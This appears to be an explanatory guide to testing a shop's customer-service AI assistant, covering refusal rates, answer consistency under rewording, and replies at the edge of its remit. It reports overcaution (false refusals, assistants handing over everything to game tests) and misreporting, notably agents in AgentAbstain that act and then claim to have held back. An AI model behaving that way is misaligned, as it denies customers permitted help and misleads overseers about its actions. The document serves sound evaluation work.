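At a minimum, the shop should report the false refusal rate on look-alikes beside the false acceptance rate, with both measured on the same version of the assistant and the same settings. It should also give the number of requests in each set and explain how it chose those requests, since both rates depend heavily on how similar the sets are. It should report the results for dangerous requests on a separate line.

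The shop should also report how many of the assistant's answers to the look-alikes were right. Arora and colleagues point out that AbstentionBench doesn't distinguish questions nobody could answer from questions too hard for the model. If the shop's assistant declines an answerable question it would have got wrong, the refusal counts as false, even though the customer has avoided a wrong answer. An assistant can also lower its false refusal rate by guessing.

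A sufficient report could be this short: "The assistant answered 9 of 300 requests it should have declined (3%). It declined 36 of 300 matched requests it should have answered (12%) and answered 250 of the other 264 correctly (95%)." The shop can then combine these results with its traffic figures and its estimate of the cost of each mistake to decide whether to change the threshold.

The shop could also set a second limit, such as 10% for false refusals. In the bell-curve example, the present assistant can't meet both limits at any threshold, because false refusals are already at 36% when false acceptances fall to 5%. The improved assistant can meet both. With the second limit, the shop has to make the assistant better at telling the requests apart, because making it more cautious is no longer enough to pass.

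## Whether consistent answers are a sign of good answers

Consistency is easier to measure than either refusal rate because the shop can compare replies without an answer key. But an assistant can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Writing the versions

The shop could start its rewording test with its 40 most common questions about returns, each written in three to five versions. The versions should differ in formality and typing, as Rotascale suggests, and also in length and irrelevant detail, as customers' messages do. The assistant should answer each version in a new conversation so that one reply can't influence the next.

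A small change in wording can turn a request into a different question:

| Version | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| May I return headphones once I have opened the box? | No, because of the hygiene rules |
| opened my headphnes, want to send them back | No |
| They were a birthday present and I've opened them. Can I return them? | No |
| I opened my headphones and they don't work. Can I return them? | Yes, because they are faulty |

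An assistant that says no to all four is wrong about the last one, yet it looks more consistent than an assistant that gets all four right.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used several checks against this drift in meaning. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the reworded questions, and a program discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that both questions asked for the same information, and another model checked that each implied the other. When people judged about 1,250 of the pairs, agreement ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the collection of questions. The remaining 2% to 8% is about as large as the 5% inconsistency that a 95% target allows, so the shop should read each pair of inconsistent answers before counting it as a fault.

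Versions that pass such checks are tidier than real messages, so the shop can add wordings from its own conversations. Faghih and colleagues expect at least as much variation from real users.

### Deciding which answers match

The tester also needs a rule for when two replies are equivalent. A workable rule for the shop is that two replies are equivalent if a customer who followed either would do the same thing and get the same result. For a return, the replies must agree on whether the shop will take the item, by when, and who pays the postage. If the assistant takes actions, the records must end up the same in both cases.

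Comparing the text itself is too strict a test of consistency. Yagubyan (2026) found in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* that fewer than 5% of agents' final replies matched word for word across repeated runs, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order.

Comparing only whether replies are right or wrong is too lenient a test of consistency. If the rule is 30 days and the assistant tells one customer 14 and another 60, the replies count as consistent because both are wrong. On mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues found that stronger models looked consistent when scored this way, but their answers still varied when each different wrong number counted as a separate answer.

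A model judge can apply the shop's rule, but the judge may be inconsistent too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between judges' verdicts when the researchers reworded the judging instructions in four ways. Human annotators rated the equivalence of the reworded instructions at only 76 out of 100 on average, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the task. Either way, the finding is another reason to keep the judge's instructions fixed.

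### What 95% could mean

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each of five versions independently gets the usual one 97.5% of the time. Two versions agree when both get the usual answer or both get the other one:

chance that a pair agrees = 0.975² + 0.025² = 95%

chance that all five agree = 0.975⁵ + 0.025⁵ = 88%

The same assistant therefore meets Rotascale's 95% target if the shop counts pairs but misses it if the shop counts whole groups. The group figure also falls as the number of versions grows, and would be 93% with three versions and 78% with ten. For 95% of groups of five to agree completely, each version would have to get the usual answer about 99% of the time.

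Published studies measure consistency in different ways. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, for about 70% to 85% of benchmark questions, models gave the same answer to every version. *RoParQ* (2025) measures how much accuracy varies between versions, which requires an answer key. Anyone setting a target of "95% consistency" needs to specify the measure, the number of versions and the rule for deciding whether answers match.

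### How much wording matters

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Rewording the questions usually changed a model's average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but up to 47% of the groups of reworded questions contained conflicting results. The average changes little because some questions go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. On one set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1's most common result across versions was as accurate as its result on the original wording, to within 0.1 percentage points, but the two results differed for 13.9% of the questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, which would still matter to the shop's customers.

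Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more consistent than smaller ones, and reasoning at length before answering also helped. The newest models in this comparison date from 2025, and there is less evidence on current models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 285 questions about difficult decisions and kept the 262 that two model judges approved. It found no reliable shift in the behaviour it studied in any of four models, but it compared overall rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

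*AlienBench* (2026) includes some of the newest models, but on a creative task. Across six wordings of one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5's average novelty score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus 5.5 scored higher on the original wording, but Astra scored higher on two of the five alternatives. Each average comes from only ten replies, and a question about a returns policy leaves much less room for variation. These results give the shop a reason to run its own test, but they don't predict how its application will score.

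### A warning that needs no answer key

Measuring consistency can reveal errors because if a question has one right answer and two replies contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the shop tests 100 such questions in five versions each. In 88 groups all the replies agree, and in the other 12 one reply contradicts the other four. At least 12 of the 500 replies must then be wrong, which the shop has learned without looking up any of its policies.

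However, 12 is only a minimum, and all 500 replies could be wrong. If the shop's documents still contain last year's returns policy, the assistant may repeat it to every customer and score 100% for consistency.

A model's consistent answers are more likely to be right, but they can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measures how often a model repeats its answer to a question and whether its most common answer is right. The two were positively correlated in all twelve comparisons, but the correlation was never above 0.6. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question were the same, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The questions included a hard science test, and an assistant that can look up the answer should do better. When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 give only answers that it had reached twice, this prevented most of its errors but not those it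 had made both times.

Consistent answers can even come with a higher risk of some mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models apply a concept in the same way across related prompts. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers accounted for benchmark performance. One possible reason is that a model with a firm misconception applies it everywhere.

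Disagreement is therefore strong evidence of an error, provided the versions really mean the same thing, while agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right. The shop needs to know both whether the replies agree and whether the usual one is correct:

| | Usual answer right | Usual answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **All versions agree** | Keep the versions as a test for future releases | Correct the document or instruction behind the answer, and contact customers who may have relied on it |
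| **Versions disagree** | Find out which wording causes the odd answer | Send these requests to staff until the cause is clear |

The rewording test sorts questions into rows by whether their answers agree, but somebody who knows the policy has to sort them into columns by whether the answers are right. When all the versions of a question get the same answer, that person only needs to check one reply. If this happens for 36 of the shop's 40 questions, staff can check 36 replies instead of 180, then read every reply to the other four.

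When a model's answers to different versions of a question disagree but at least one is correct, Faghih and colleagues argue that the model has learned the answer and only needs help retrieving it. This argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions, because an assistant that guessed at random would get at least one of five versions right 97% of the time. They also had models reword each question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more right answers, but some also gave many more wrong ones. For Qwen3 8B, right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and wrong ones from 48.3% to 76.3%, because the model declined far less often.

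### Agents that use the same tools each time

Yagubyan tested whether consistency predicts success for agents that act through tools. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks included looking up a contact, scheduling a meeting and calculating the value of stock. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

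For each model and task, one score measured how similar the sequence of tools was from run to run, and another measured how similar the details the agent entered were, such as search terms and dates. The sequences were more stable, averaging 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for the details. When the sequence was stable (0.90 or higher), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less stable. Variation in the details was only weakly correlated with success (0.12), probably because many differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search.

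The 29-point gap is large, but the correlation between a stable sequence and success was only 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in success. The many runs also came from just 19 tasks. A vague or difficult task may make all six models less stable and less successful, so their results are not independent. With 19 independent observations, a correlation of 0.32 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.68, which includes zero.

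Some of the link between consistency and correctness comes from the marking scheme. A run counted as correct only if the agent had used every required tool, so an agent that sometimes skipped one lost points for both stability and correctness. Even in the stable group, about one run in ten failed.

The shop could reasonably use unstable sequences to choose which conversations to read first, but it should still check the result when the sequence is stable. It also can't assume that varied details are harmless, because the assistant could use the same sequence of tools in two runs but enter a refund of £40 in one and £400 in the other.

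Yagubyan suggests watching only the first two tool calls, since 60% of divergences began there. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely ones. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same request should produce the same reply.

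Even a model that always picks the most likely next token may give different answers to the same prompt, because computers round numbers as they add them. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice.

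Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test of this effect with a large Qwen model. Researchers asked it to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and received 80 different replies. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference shouldn't count against the model under the shop's rule. When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

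The shop may not be able to set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

The model is also only one source of variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the causes by the part of the system where they arise:

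| Cause | Example in the shop | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | The assistant escalates a case instead of looking up the order | Lower the temperature, if the model allows it |
| Provider's servers | A busy hour changes the batch size | Very little, unless it runs the model itself |
| Supplied information | A search finds a different policy page | Save the documents and reuse them in the test |
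| Surrounding software | A badly formatted reply triggers a retry | Keep the software fixed and log each retry |
| Tools and records | The parcel has moved since the last run | Reset the records before each run |

In the last case, a different answer may be the right one.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that regression tests and model judges often rely on the assumption that a temperature of zero gives repeatable output. The shop should therefore run each wording several times before attributing a difference to the wording. If 3% of pairs disagree with identical wording and 5% disagree with varied wording, rewording explains only about two percentage points of the disagreement.

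### Removing the randomness

Even if the shop could remove all the randomness, its assistant might not improve. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents that operate ordinary desktop software. One agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

They then set the temperature to zero and removed the effect of batch size for three smaller models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Fixing a model's choices in this way improves its results only if those choices are good.

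Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, the share completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. Part of this gain may come from telling the agents what the grading program checked, since the researchers drew on that program when rewriting the tasks. The shop can't rewrite its customers' messages, but its assistant can ask what they mean. If a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order", the assistant should ask which one, because always cancelling the newer order would be consistent but often wrong.

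## What the right behaviour is at the edge of an assistant's remit

A shop's assistant is right to ask which of two orders a customer wants to cancel, even though asking neither completes the task nor declines it. Many requests at the edge of an assistant's remit call for this kind of reply. Rotascale's target for these requests is "appropriate hedging", reasoning that visible hesitation at least warns users to check. To score this, the shop has to decide which replies are appropriate in each case.

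### Four boundaries and six replies

| Boundary | What is at the edge | Request to the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A topic close to the assistant's job | Which of these two kettles is quieter? |
| Knowledge | A question that its information only partly covers | I replaced the plug on my kettle and now the element has failed. Does the warranty apply? |
| Policy | A case that the rules did not foresee | My return is a day late because the courier lost it for a week. Can I still have a refund? |
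| Ability | A task that its tools may be unable to finish | Please refund these three orders, which I split over two cards. |

The boundaries differ in what the assistant lacks. At the knowledge boundary it lacks a fact, at the policy boundary it lacks the authority to make an exception, and at the ability boundary it may lack a tool. At the scope boundary it may lack only permission to discuss the subject.

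The assistant also has more than two ways to reply. For the warranty question, they include:

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer | Yes, send it in. |
| Answer in part | We repair manufacturing faults for two years, but our terms don't mention kettles with a replaced plug. |
| State uncertainty | I think it's covered, but I'm not certain. |
| Ask a question | Who replaced the plug? |
| Decline with a pointer | I can't assess warranty claims. Please email the repairs team. |
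| Hand over | I've passed your details to the repairs team, who will contact you tomorrow. |

A judge that records only "answered" or "refused" would probably group the first three replies together, although only the partial answer keeps to the shop's documents. "I think it's covered" is the same guess as "yes" in a less confident tone. The judge would also treat the last two replies alike, although one of them leaves the customer to start again. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automated checks, distinguishes these two. It counts opening a ticket for a human specialist as connecting the customer with a person, but not giving out an email address or phone number.

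The judge also needs a record of what the assistant did, as well as its reply. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other a single change, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool, means it should decline or ask. On the tasks where agents should have held back, they did so and explained themselves 59.9% of the time. They went ahead 19.7% of the time and stopped without a clear explanation 17.8% of the time. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have held back. If the shop's assistant cancels an order and then says it is waiting for the customer's confirmation, a judge that reads only the reply will pass it.

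### Declining everything outside the remit

The simplest policy is a strict remit, where the shop lists what the assistant may do and the assistant declines everything else. Staff can explain the rule in a sentence, and the assistant won't give advice on subjects that nobody at the shop has checked. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) applies a similar standard to workplace agents, which should acknowledge their limits, ask for clarification or stop when a question falls outside their scope. Lei, Gumma and colleagues go further and argue that a model that can't recognise an obviously off-topic question can't be trusted with a complicated policy, so even a harmless answer to such a question is a warning sign.

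Their OffTopicEval tests include a harder version of the exam questions they put to 21 specialised assistants. A language model rewrote each question to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping its content, for example by presenting an algebra problem as a banking query. For the English tests, the results were:

| Model | Requests within the remit accepted | Plain exam questions declined | Disguised exam questions declined |
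|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% |

Answering one out-of-scope question can also make an assistant more likely to answer others. After an HR assistant built on Llama-3.3 answered a disguised question, the share of plain exam questions it declined fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Gemma-3's handling of plain questions barely changed in the same test.

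These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results show that a model can decline plain off-topic questions and still answer disguised ones. They give less support to the idea that off-topic answers reveal a general loss of control, because Claude 3.5 Haiku declined only 8% of the plain questions but still declined 78% of the disguised ones.

An algebra answer is a minor embarrassment for the shop. A strict remit does more harm to customers with reasonable questions. Someone choosing between two kettles is about to spend money, and a bare refusal may send them to another shop. A strict remit also doesn't help the assistant handle the warranty, the late return or the split refund, because all three are within its job.

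### Giving the most helpful reply within the rules

OpenAI has trained its models to look for something useful to say even when they can't give a full answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During training, each reply earns

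reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe reply with useful alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If a customer asks which cleaning products make a toxic gas when mixed, the assistant can leave out the combinations and warn the customer never to mix any of them.

Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of a small model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The versions differed only in this part of their training. Safe replies were graded for helpfulness from 1 (no value, such as a bare refusal) to 4 (a complete answer). On malicious prompts, the new training raised the average grade by more than one point. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, outside reviewers rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers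 found the new version more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old one more helpful in 30%.

The gain in helpfulness is large, and training is the likely cause because the models were matched. But the prompts covered topics like crime, hate speech and private data, so the result is weak evidence about warranty questions. A general explanation of consumer law could be safe by OpenAI's standard and still mislead a customer about what the shop will do. To use the same principle, the shop would have to replace "safe" with "supported by our documents and allowed by our policy". The partial answer about the warranty meets that standard. This approach is also harder to test than a strict remit, since someone has to judge how helpful each reply is.

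A shop can combine the two approaches. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its models should follow the developer's instructions except in categories that require refusal or safe completion, so the shop can set a narrow remit and OpenAI's rules on danger still apply inside it. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, the right reply also depends on the assistant's job. A general assistant should probably provide certain medical information that a customer-service agent for a non-medical business should hesitate to give, and the customer-service agent should point the user to better resources. Another compromise, from *ALTSTEER* (2026), is to add explanations and alternatives to refusals without changing which requests are refused. For the kettle question, the assistant would decline to compare the two kettles and link to their product pages.

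### Asking or handing over when in doubt

Doubt is easiest to resolve before the assistant acts. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios and found that telling agents to quit when unsure made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends a different response for each kind of doubt. If a detail is missing, the agent should ask for that detail by name. The agent should pause if a tool hasn't confirmed that an action worked, and it should seek confirmation before a high-impact action. The organisation should decide in advance which actions are high-impact, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request.

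Models tend to ask clarifying questions too rarely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant documents made clarifying questions rarer still, which is a concern for an assistant that looks up the returns policy before replying. Su and Cardie conclude that the models notice ambiguity but don't act on it. The models may be worse at noticing it than this suggests, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous.

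Newer models ask more often, but not always about what the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the models' 609 questions, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, and more than half concerned something the user had already said. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents on mobile phones, the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply.

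An otherwise capable agent can fail at a task because it doesn't ask for missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let agents ask a simulated colleague for them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 90.7% when it had all the details from the start and 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. The tasks were designed so that guessing would almost never work, so the drop would be smaller on ordinary requests.

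Too many questions are also a nuisance. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared human and model behaviour and found that people often leave ambiguous phrases unresolved when the task doesn't depend on them. A question is useful if the answer could change what the assistant does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this by how much worse an agent's plan becomes when a fact is missing, and it includes missing facts that make no difference. "Which order do you want to cancel?" is a useful question by this test, but "Who replaced the plug?" is not, because the shop's terms wouldn't address the case whatever the customer said.

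Handing over has costs that depend on timing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in which staff supervised an AI agent and took over some of its chats. They compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish:

| How the chat was handled | Chat length | Customer rating (out of 5) |
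|---|---|---|
| Software passed it on because the problem was beyond the agent | 19% longer | No clear change |
| Software passed it on because the customer was frustrated | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |
| A supervisor chose to step in | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| The agent finished alone | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |

Customers whose chats the software handed over because of frustration were also six percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem. They had usually spent longer with the agent before the handover, and the staff who took over put in less effort. The experiment assigned workers at random, but not the reasons for a handover, so some of these differences may reflect the customers themselves. Even so, the results favour handing over the split-card refund as soon as the assistant recognises it, rather than after three failed attempts.

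### When the right course is a diversion

Sometimes the assistant should do something other than what the customer asked for. For example, a customer asks to cancel an order, but the look-up shows that the parcel has already left the warehouse. The assistant can't cancel the order, but it should explain how to return the parcel.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions of this kind in industrial data analysis. Its 97 tasks follow a quality control method in which each analysis is valid only if an earlier check has passed. For example, if a factory's process is unstable, the agent shouldn't calculate how well the process meets its specifications. The data determine whether the agent should go ahead (48 tasks), switch to another analysis (18) or stop (31). Thirteen agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, attempted every task three times.

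On the diversion tasks, 11 of the 13 agents never got all three attempts at any task right, and the best agent got all three right on 2 of the 18 tasks. In 216 of the 234 first attempts, the agent went on to run the calculation that the failed check had ruled out. The agents often had the information they needed. Across all the tasks, Peng and colleagues found 174 errors in which the agent had correctly computed the failing check before running the forbidden analysis.

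The scoring is strict, since it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts who read a sample of reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the decisions where they should have diverted or stopped, with a range of 31% to 61%. That is still a high rate, although industrial statistics is very different work from dealing with parcels. The shop should include a few diversions in its test set, because an assistant could do well on yes-or-no cases and still fail these.

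### Labelling and scoring the cases

To measure "appropriate hedging", the shop can label each type of reply to each case as acceptable or unacceptable before it sees what the assistant does. It can then weight each unacceptable type by harm, for example 1 for wasting the customer's time, 5 for a wrong answer the customer may act on, and 20 for a wrong change to an order or payment.

| Request | Acceptable replies | Harm of some other replies |
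|---|---|---|
| Which kettle is quieter? | Decline with a link to the product pages | Guess: 5. Hand over: 1 |
| Does the warranty apply after I replaced the plug? | Answer in part, or hand over | "Yes" or "no": 5. Ask who replaced it: 1 |
| Can I have a refund if the courier made me a day late? | Agree, or hand over | Refuse: 5 |
| Refund three orders split over two cards | Hand over | Refund the wrong card: 20 |
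| "Cancel my order", with two orders open | Ask which one | Cancel either: 20. Hand over: 1 |

The labels should also describe what an acceptable reply contains. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, penalises an agent that fails to ask when a request is ambiguous. It also penalises a vague question such as "What would you like to do?" when the customer has already stated a goal. In the last case, the assistant should name the two orders.

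Suppose an assistant called Bold guesses about the kettle, says yes to the warranty question and handles the other three cases acceptably. Another, called Timid, hands over all five, which is acceptable in three of them. Both have a boundary rate of 60%. But Bold's errors are dangerous while Timid's are only irritating, so weighting them by harm gives Bold a total of 10, or 2 per case, and Timid a total of 2, or 0.4 per case.

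Two or three of the shop's managers should label the cases independently. Each manager can also write the reply they would give, and the shop can score it against the other managers' labels. If the managers average 85%, an assistant that scores 90% isn't necessarily better than they are, because it may just agree more with the people who wrote the final answer key. The shop should publish the managers' average beside the assistant's score and treat differences above that average as weak evidence.

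Experts can disagree even in a field with written standards. The experts who reviewed decisions for Peng and colleagues agreed with the benchmark's label in 39 of 40 cases where the agent should not have gone ahead, but in only 16 of 20 where it should have. Lei, Gumma and colleagues kept a question as within the remit only if all three annotators agreed. This makes the score easier to interpret but removes the cases nearest the edge. The shop should keep its disputed cases and either accept both managers' replies or settle the policy behind the dispute.

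### Exposing an assistant that hedges on everything

Timid's low harm score shows how easily a team can game a boundary test. An assistant that hands over every conversation will do well on any test set that contains only difficult cases. If the judge only looks for hedging, an assistant that ends every reply with "please check with our staff" will also do well.

As in the refusal tests, the remedy is to pair each case with an easy look-alike that deserves a plain answer or a completed task:

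| Boundary case | Paired easy case |
|---|---|
| Which kettle is quieter? | Which kettle did I order in May? |
| Warranty on a kettle with a replaced plug | Warranty on an unaltered kettle with a manufacturing fault |
| Return a day late because of the courier | Return of an unopened lamp after ten days |
| Refund of three orders split over two cards | Refund of one returned order to one card |
| "Cancel my order", with two orders open | "Cancel my order", with one order open |

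In the easy cases, a needless handover, question or warning counts as a failure. A pair counts as a success only if the assistant handles both requests correctly. If Bold completes all five easy cases, it succeeds on three pairs out of five. Timid succeeds on no pairs because it hands over all five easy cases.

Liu and colleagues score their tasks in this way, so an agent that always acts and an agent that always refuses both get zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 59.4%. Gemini did better on tasks where the agent should act (90.5% against 76.5%), and Opus on tasks where it should hold back (79.0% against 65.4%). The shop should report both halves as well as the paired score, because the two models would fail its customers in different ways.

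Pairs can also show whether a new instruction improves one kind of decision but worsens the other. When Peng and colleagues told agents that justified stopping counted as finishing the job, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on decisions where it should not go ahead, but fell from 82% to 67% where it should. In a follow-up test on 32 tasks, they stated the rules for each check without mentioning completion. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy then rose by 25 percentage points where it should hold back and barely fell where it should go ahead, but Astra's fell by 42 points where it should go ahead.

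For clarifying questions, Trinh and colleagues use a score that falls when an agent asks about everything:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = missing details the agent asked about ÷ all missing details

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five missing details has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The score doesn't reflect how much each detail matters, and the shop would still want to give more weight to a question that prevents a wrong cancellation than to one that settles the colour of a lamp.

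Evaluators also need to check whether offers to connect users with a person lead to actual handovers. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a randomised test of a new version of an assistant in live use, with about 1,300 users in each group. The share of replies that made such an offer fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, but the rate of actual handovers barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%. Most of the offers that disappeared had apparently not led to handovers. A judge that gave credit for each offer would have scored the old version higher.

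## How improving one metric changes the others

If the shop tells its assistant to hand over more requests, the assistant will probably do better on boundary cases but complete fewer tasks. Most changes improve some metrics and worsen others, so a team has to rerun all its tests after each change.

### Three settings for one assistant

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 1,000 requests, of which it should answer 900 and decline 100. The assistant answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the shop tries three settings:

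| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| Accuracy of answers within the remit | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| Tasks completed, out of 900 | 794 | 787 | 662 |
| Task completion rate | 88% | 87% | 74% |
| Wrong answers within the remit | 88 | 41 | 14 |
| Answers it should have withheld | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| All bad answers | 108 | 49 | 17 |

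At the middle setting, for example, the assistant declines 72 of the 900 requests and answers 828. It gets 787 right, which is 95% of the requests it answers and 87% of all 900.

No setting meets both of Rotascale's targets, 90% completion and under 5% false acceptance. But the middle setting is clearly better than the low one. It withholds 66 more answers, only 7 of which were right, so completion barely changes while bad answers fall by more than half. The high setting withholds another 158 answers, of which 125 were right. It gives up almost four right answers for each additional bad one it prevents, so it makes sense only if a bad answer does about four times as much harm as a right one does good.

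Real systems can show the same pattern. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026), a system that answered questions from misleading documents was right 52.6% of the time. Declining the 20% of questions with the lowest confidence raised its accuracy on the rest to 62.0%, and declining half raised it to 78.0%. Out of 100 questions, the first 20 refusals removed about 17 wrong answers and 3 right ones, while the next 30 removed about 19 wrong and 11 right. These gains depended on a good confidence score. With a standard relevance score, declining more questions barely improved accuracy.

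Other settings can make an assistant more or less cautious by accident. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models at different levels of reasoning effort. When Grok-3 mini reasoned for longer on short factual questions, it made fewer errors, but 93.1% of the errors it avoided became refusals. Longer reasoning made gpt-oss-20b less cautious, and 95.0% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined.

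### Six other changes

| Change | What usually improves | What often gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | False acceptances | False refusals, completion |
| More retrieved documents | Completion | False acceptances |
| Stored answers | Consistency, speed | Accuracy on similar but different questions |
| Clarifying questions | Boundary cases, wrong actions | Length of conversations |
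| A second model that checks | Bad answers that reach customers | Completion |
| Handover | Boundary cases, wrong actions | Completion, staff time |

**Stricter instructions.** Models are commonly instructed to answer only from the supplied documents. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this instruction on questions about the video game Minecraft, some about items too new for the models or their documents to cover. Six open models in nine configurations declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When the instructions let them use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. The search had found the right passage for 46% of the answerable questions, so many of the refusals under the documents-only instruction followed it correctly. A shop in this position should improve its search before it rewrites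 the instruction.

Careful wording of the instructions can avoid much of the loss in correct answers. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) tested three sets of instructions on a system built on an older OpenAI model. Compared with the default, one set raised acceptable replies to unanswerable requests from 53.2% to 84.3% and kept correct answers to trivia questions at about 88%. Another raised acceptable replies to 83.0% but cut correct answers to 74.8%.

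The effect also depends on the task. The general rules that Commey added to Qwen 2.5's instructions made its answers from documents much worse, but raised its passes on a data extraction test from 4 to 22 out of 30.

Retrieving more documents helps an assistant answer questions but can make it worse at noticing when it has no answer. When Thakur and colleagues gave eight models ten passages per question instead of five, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.2%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models acknowledged as unanswerable fell from 52.4% to 49.9%. In a larger comparison, allowing up to two further rounds of search reduced that share from 56.4% to 46.4% and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

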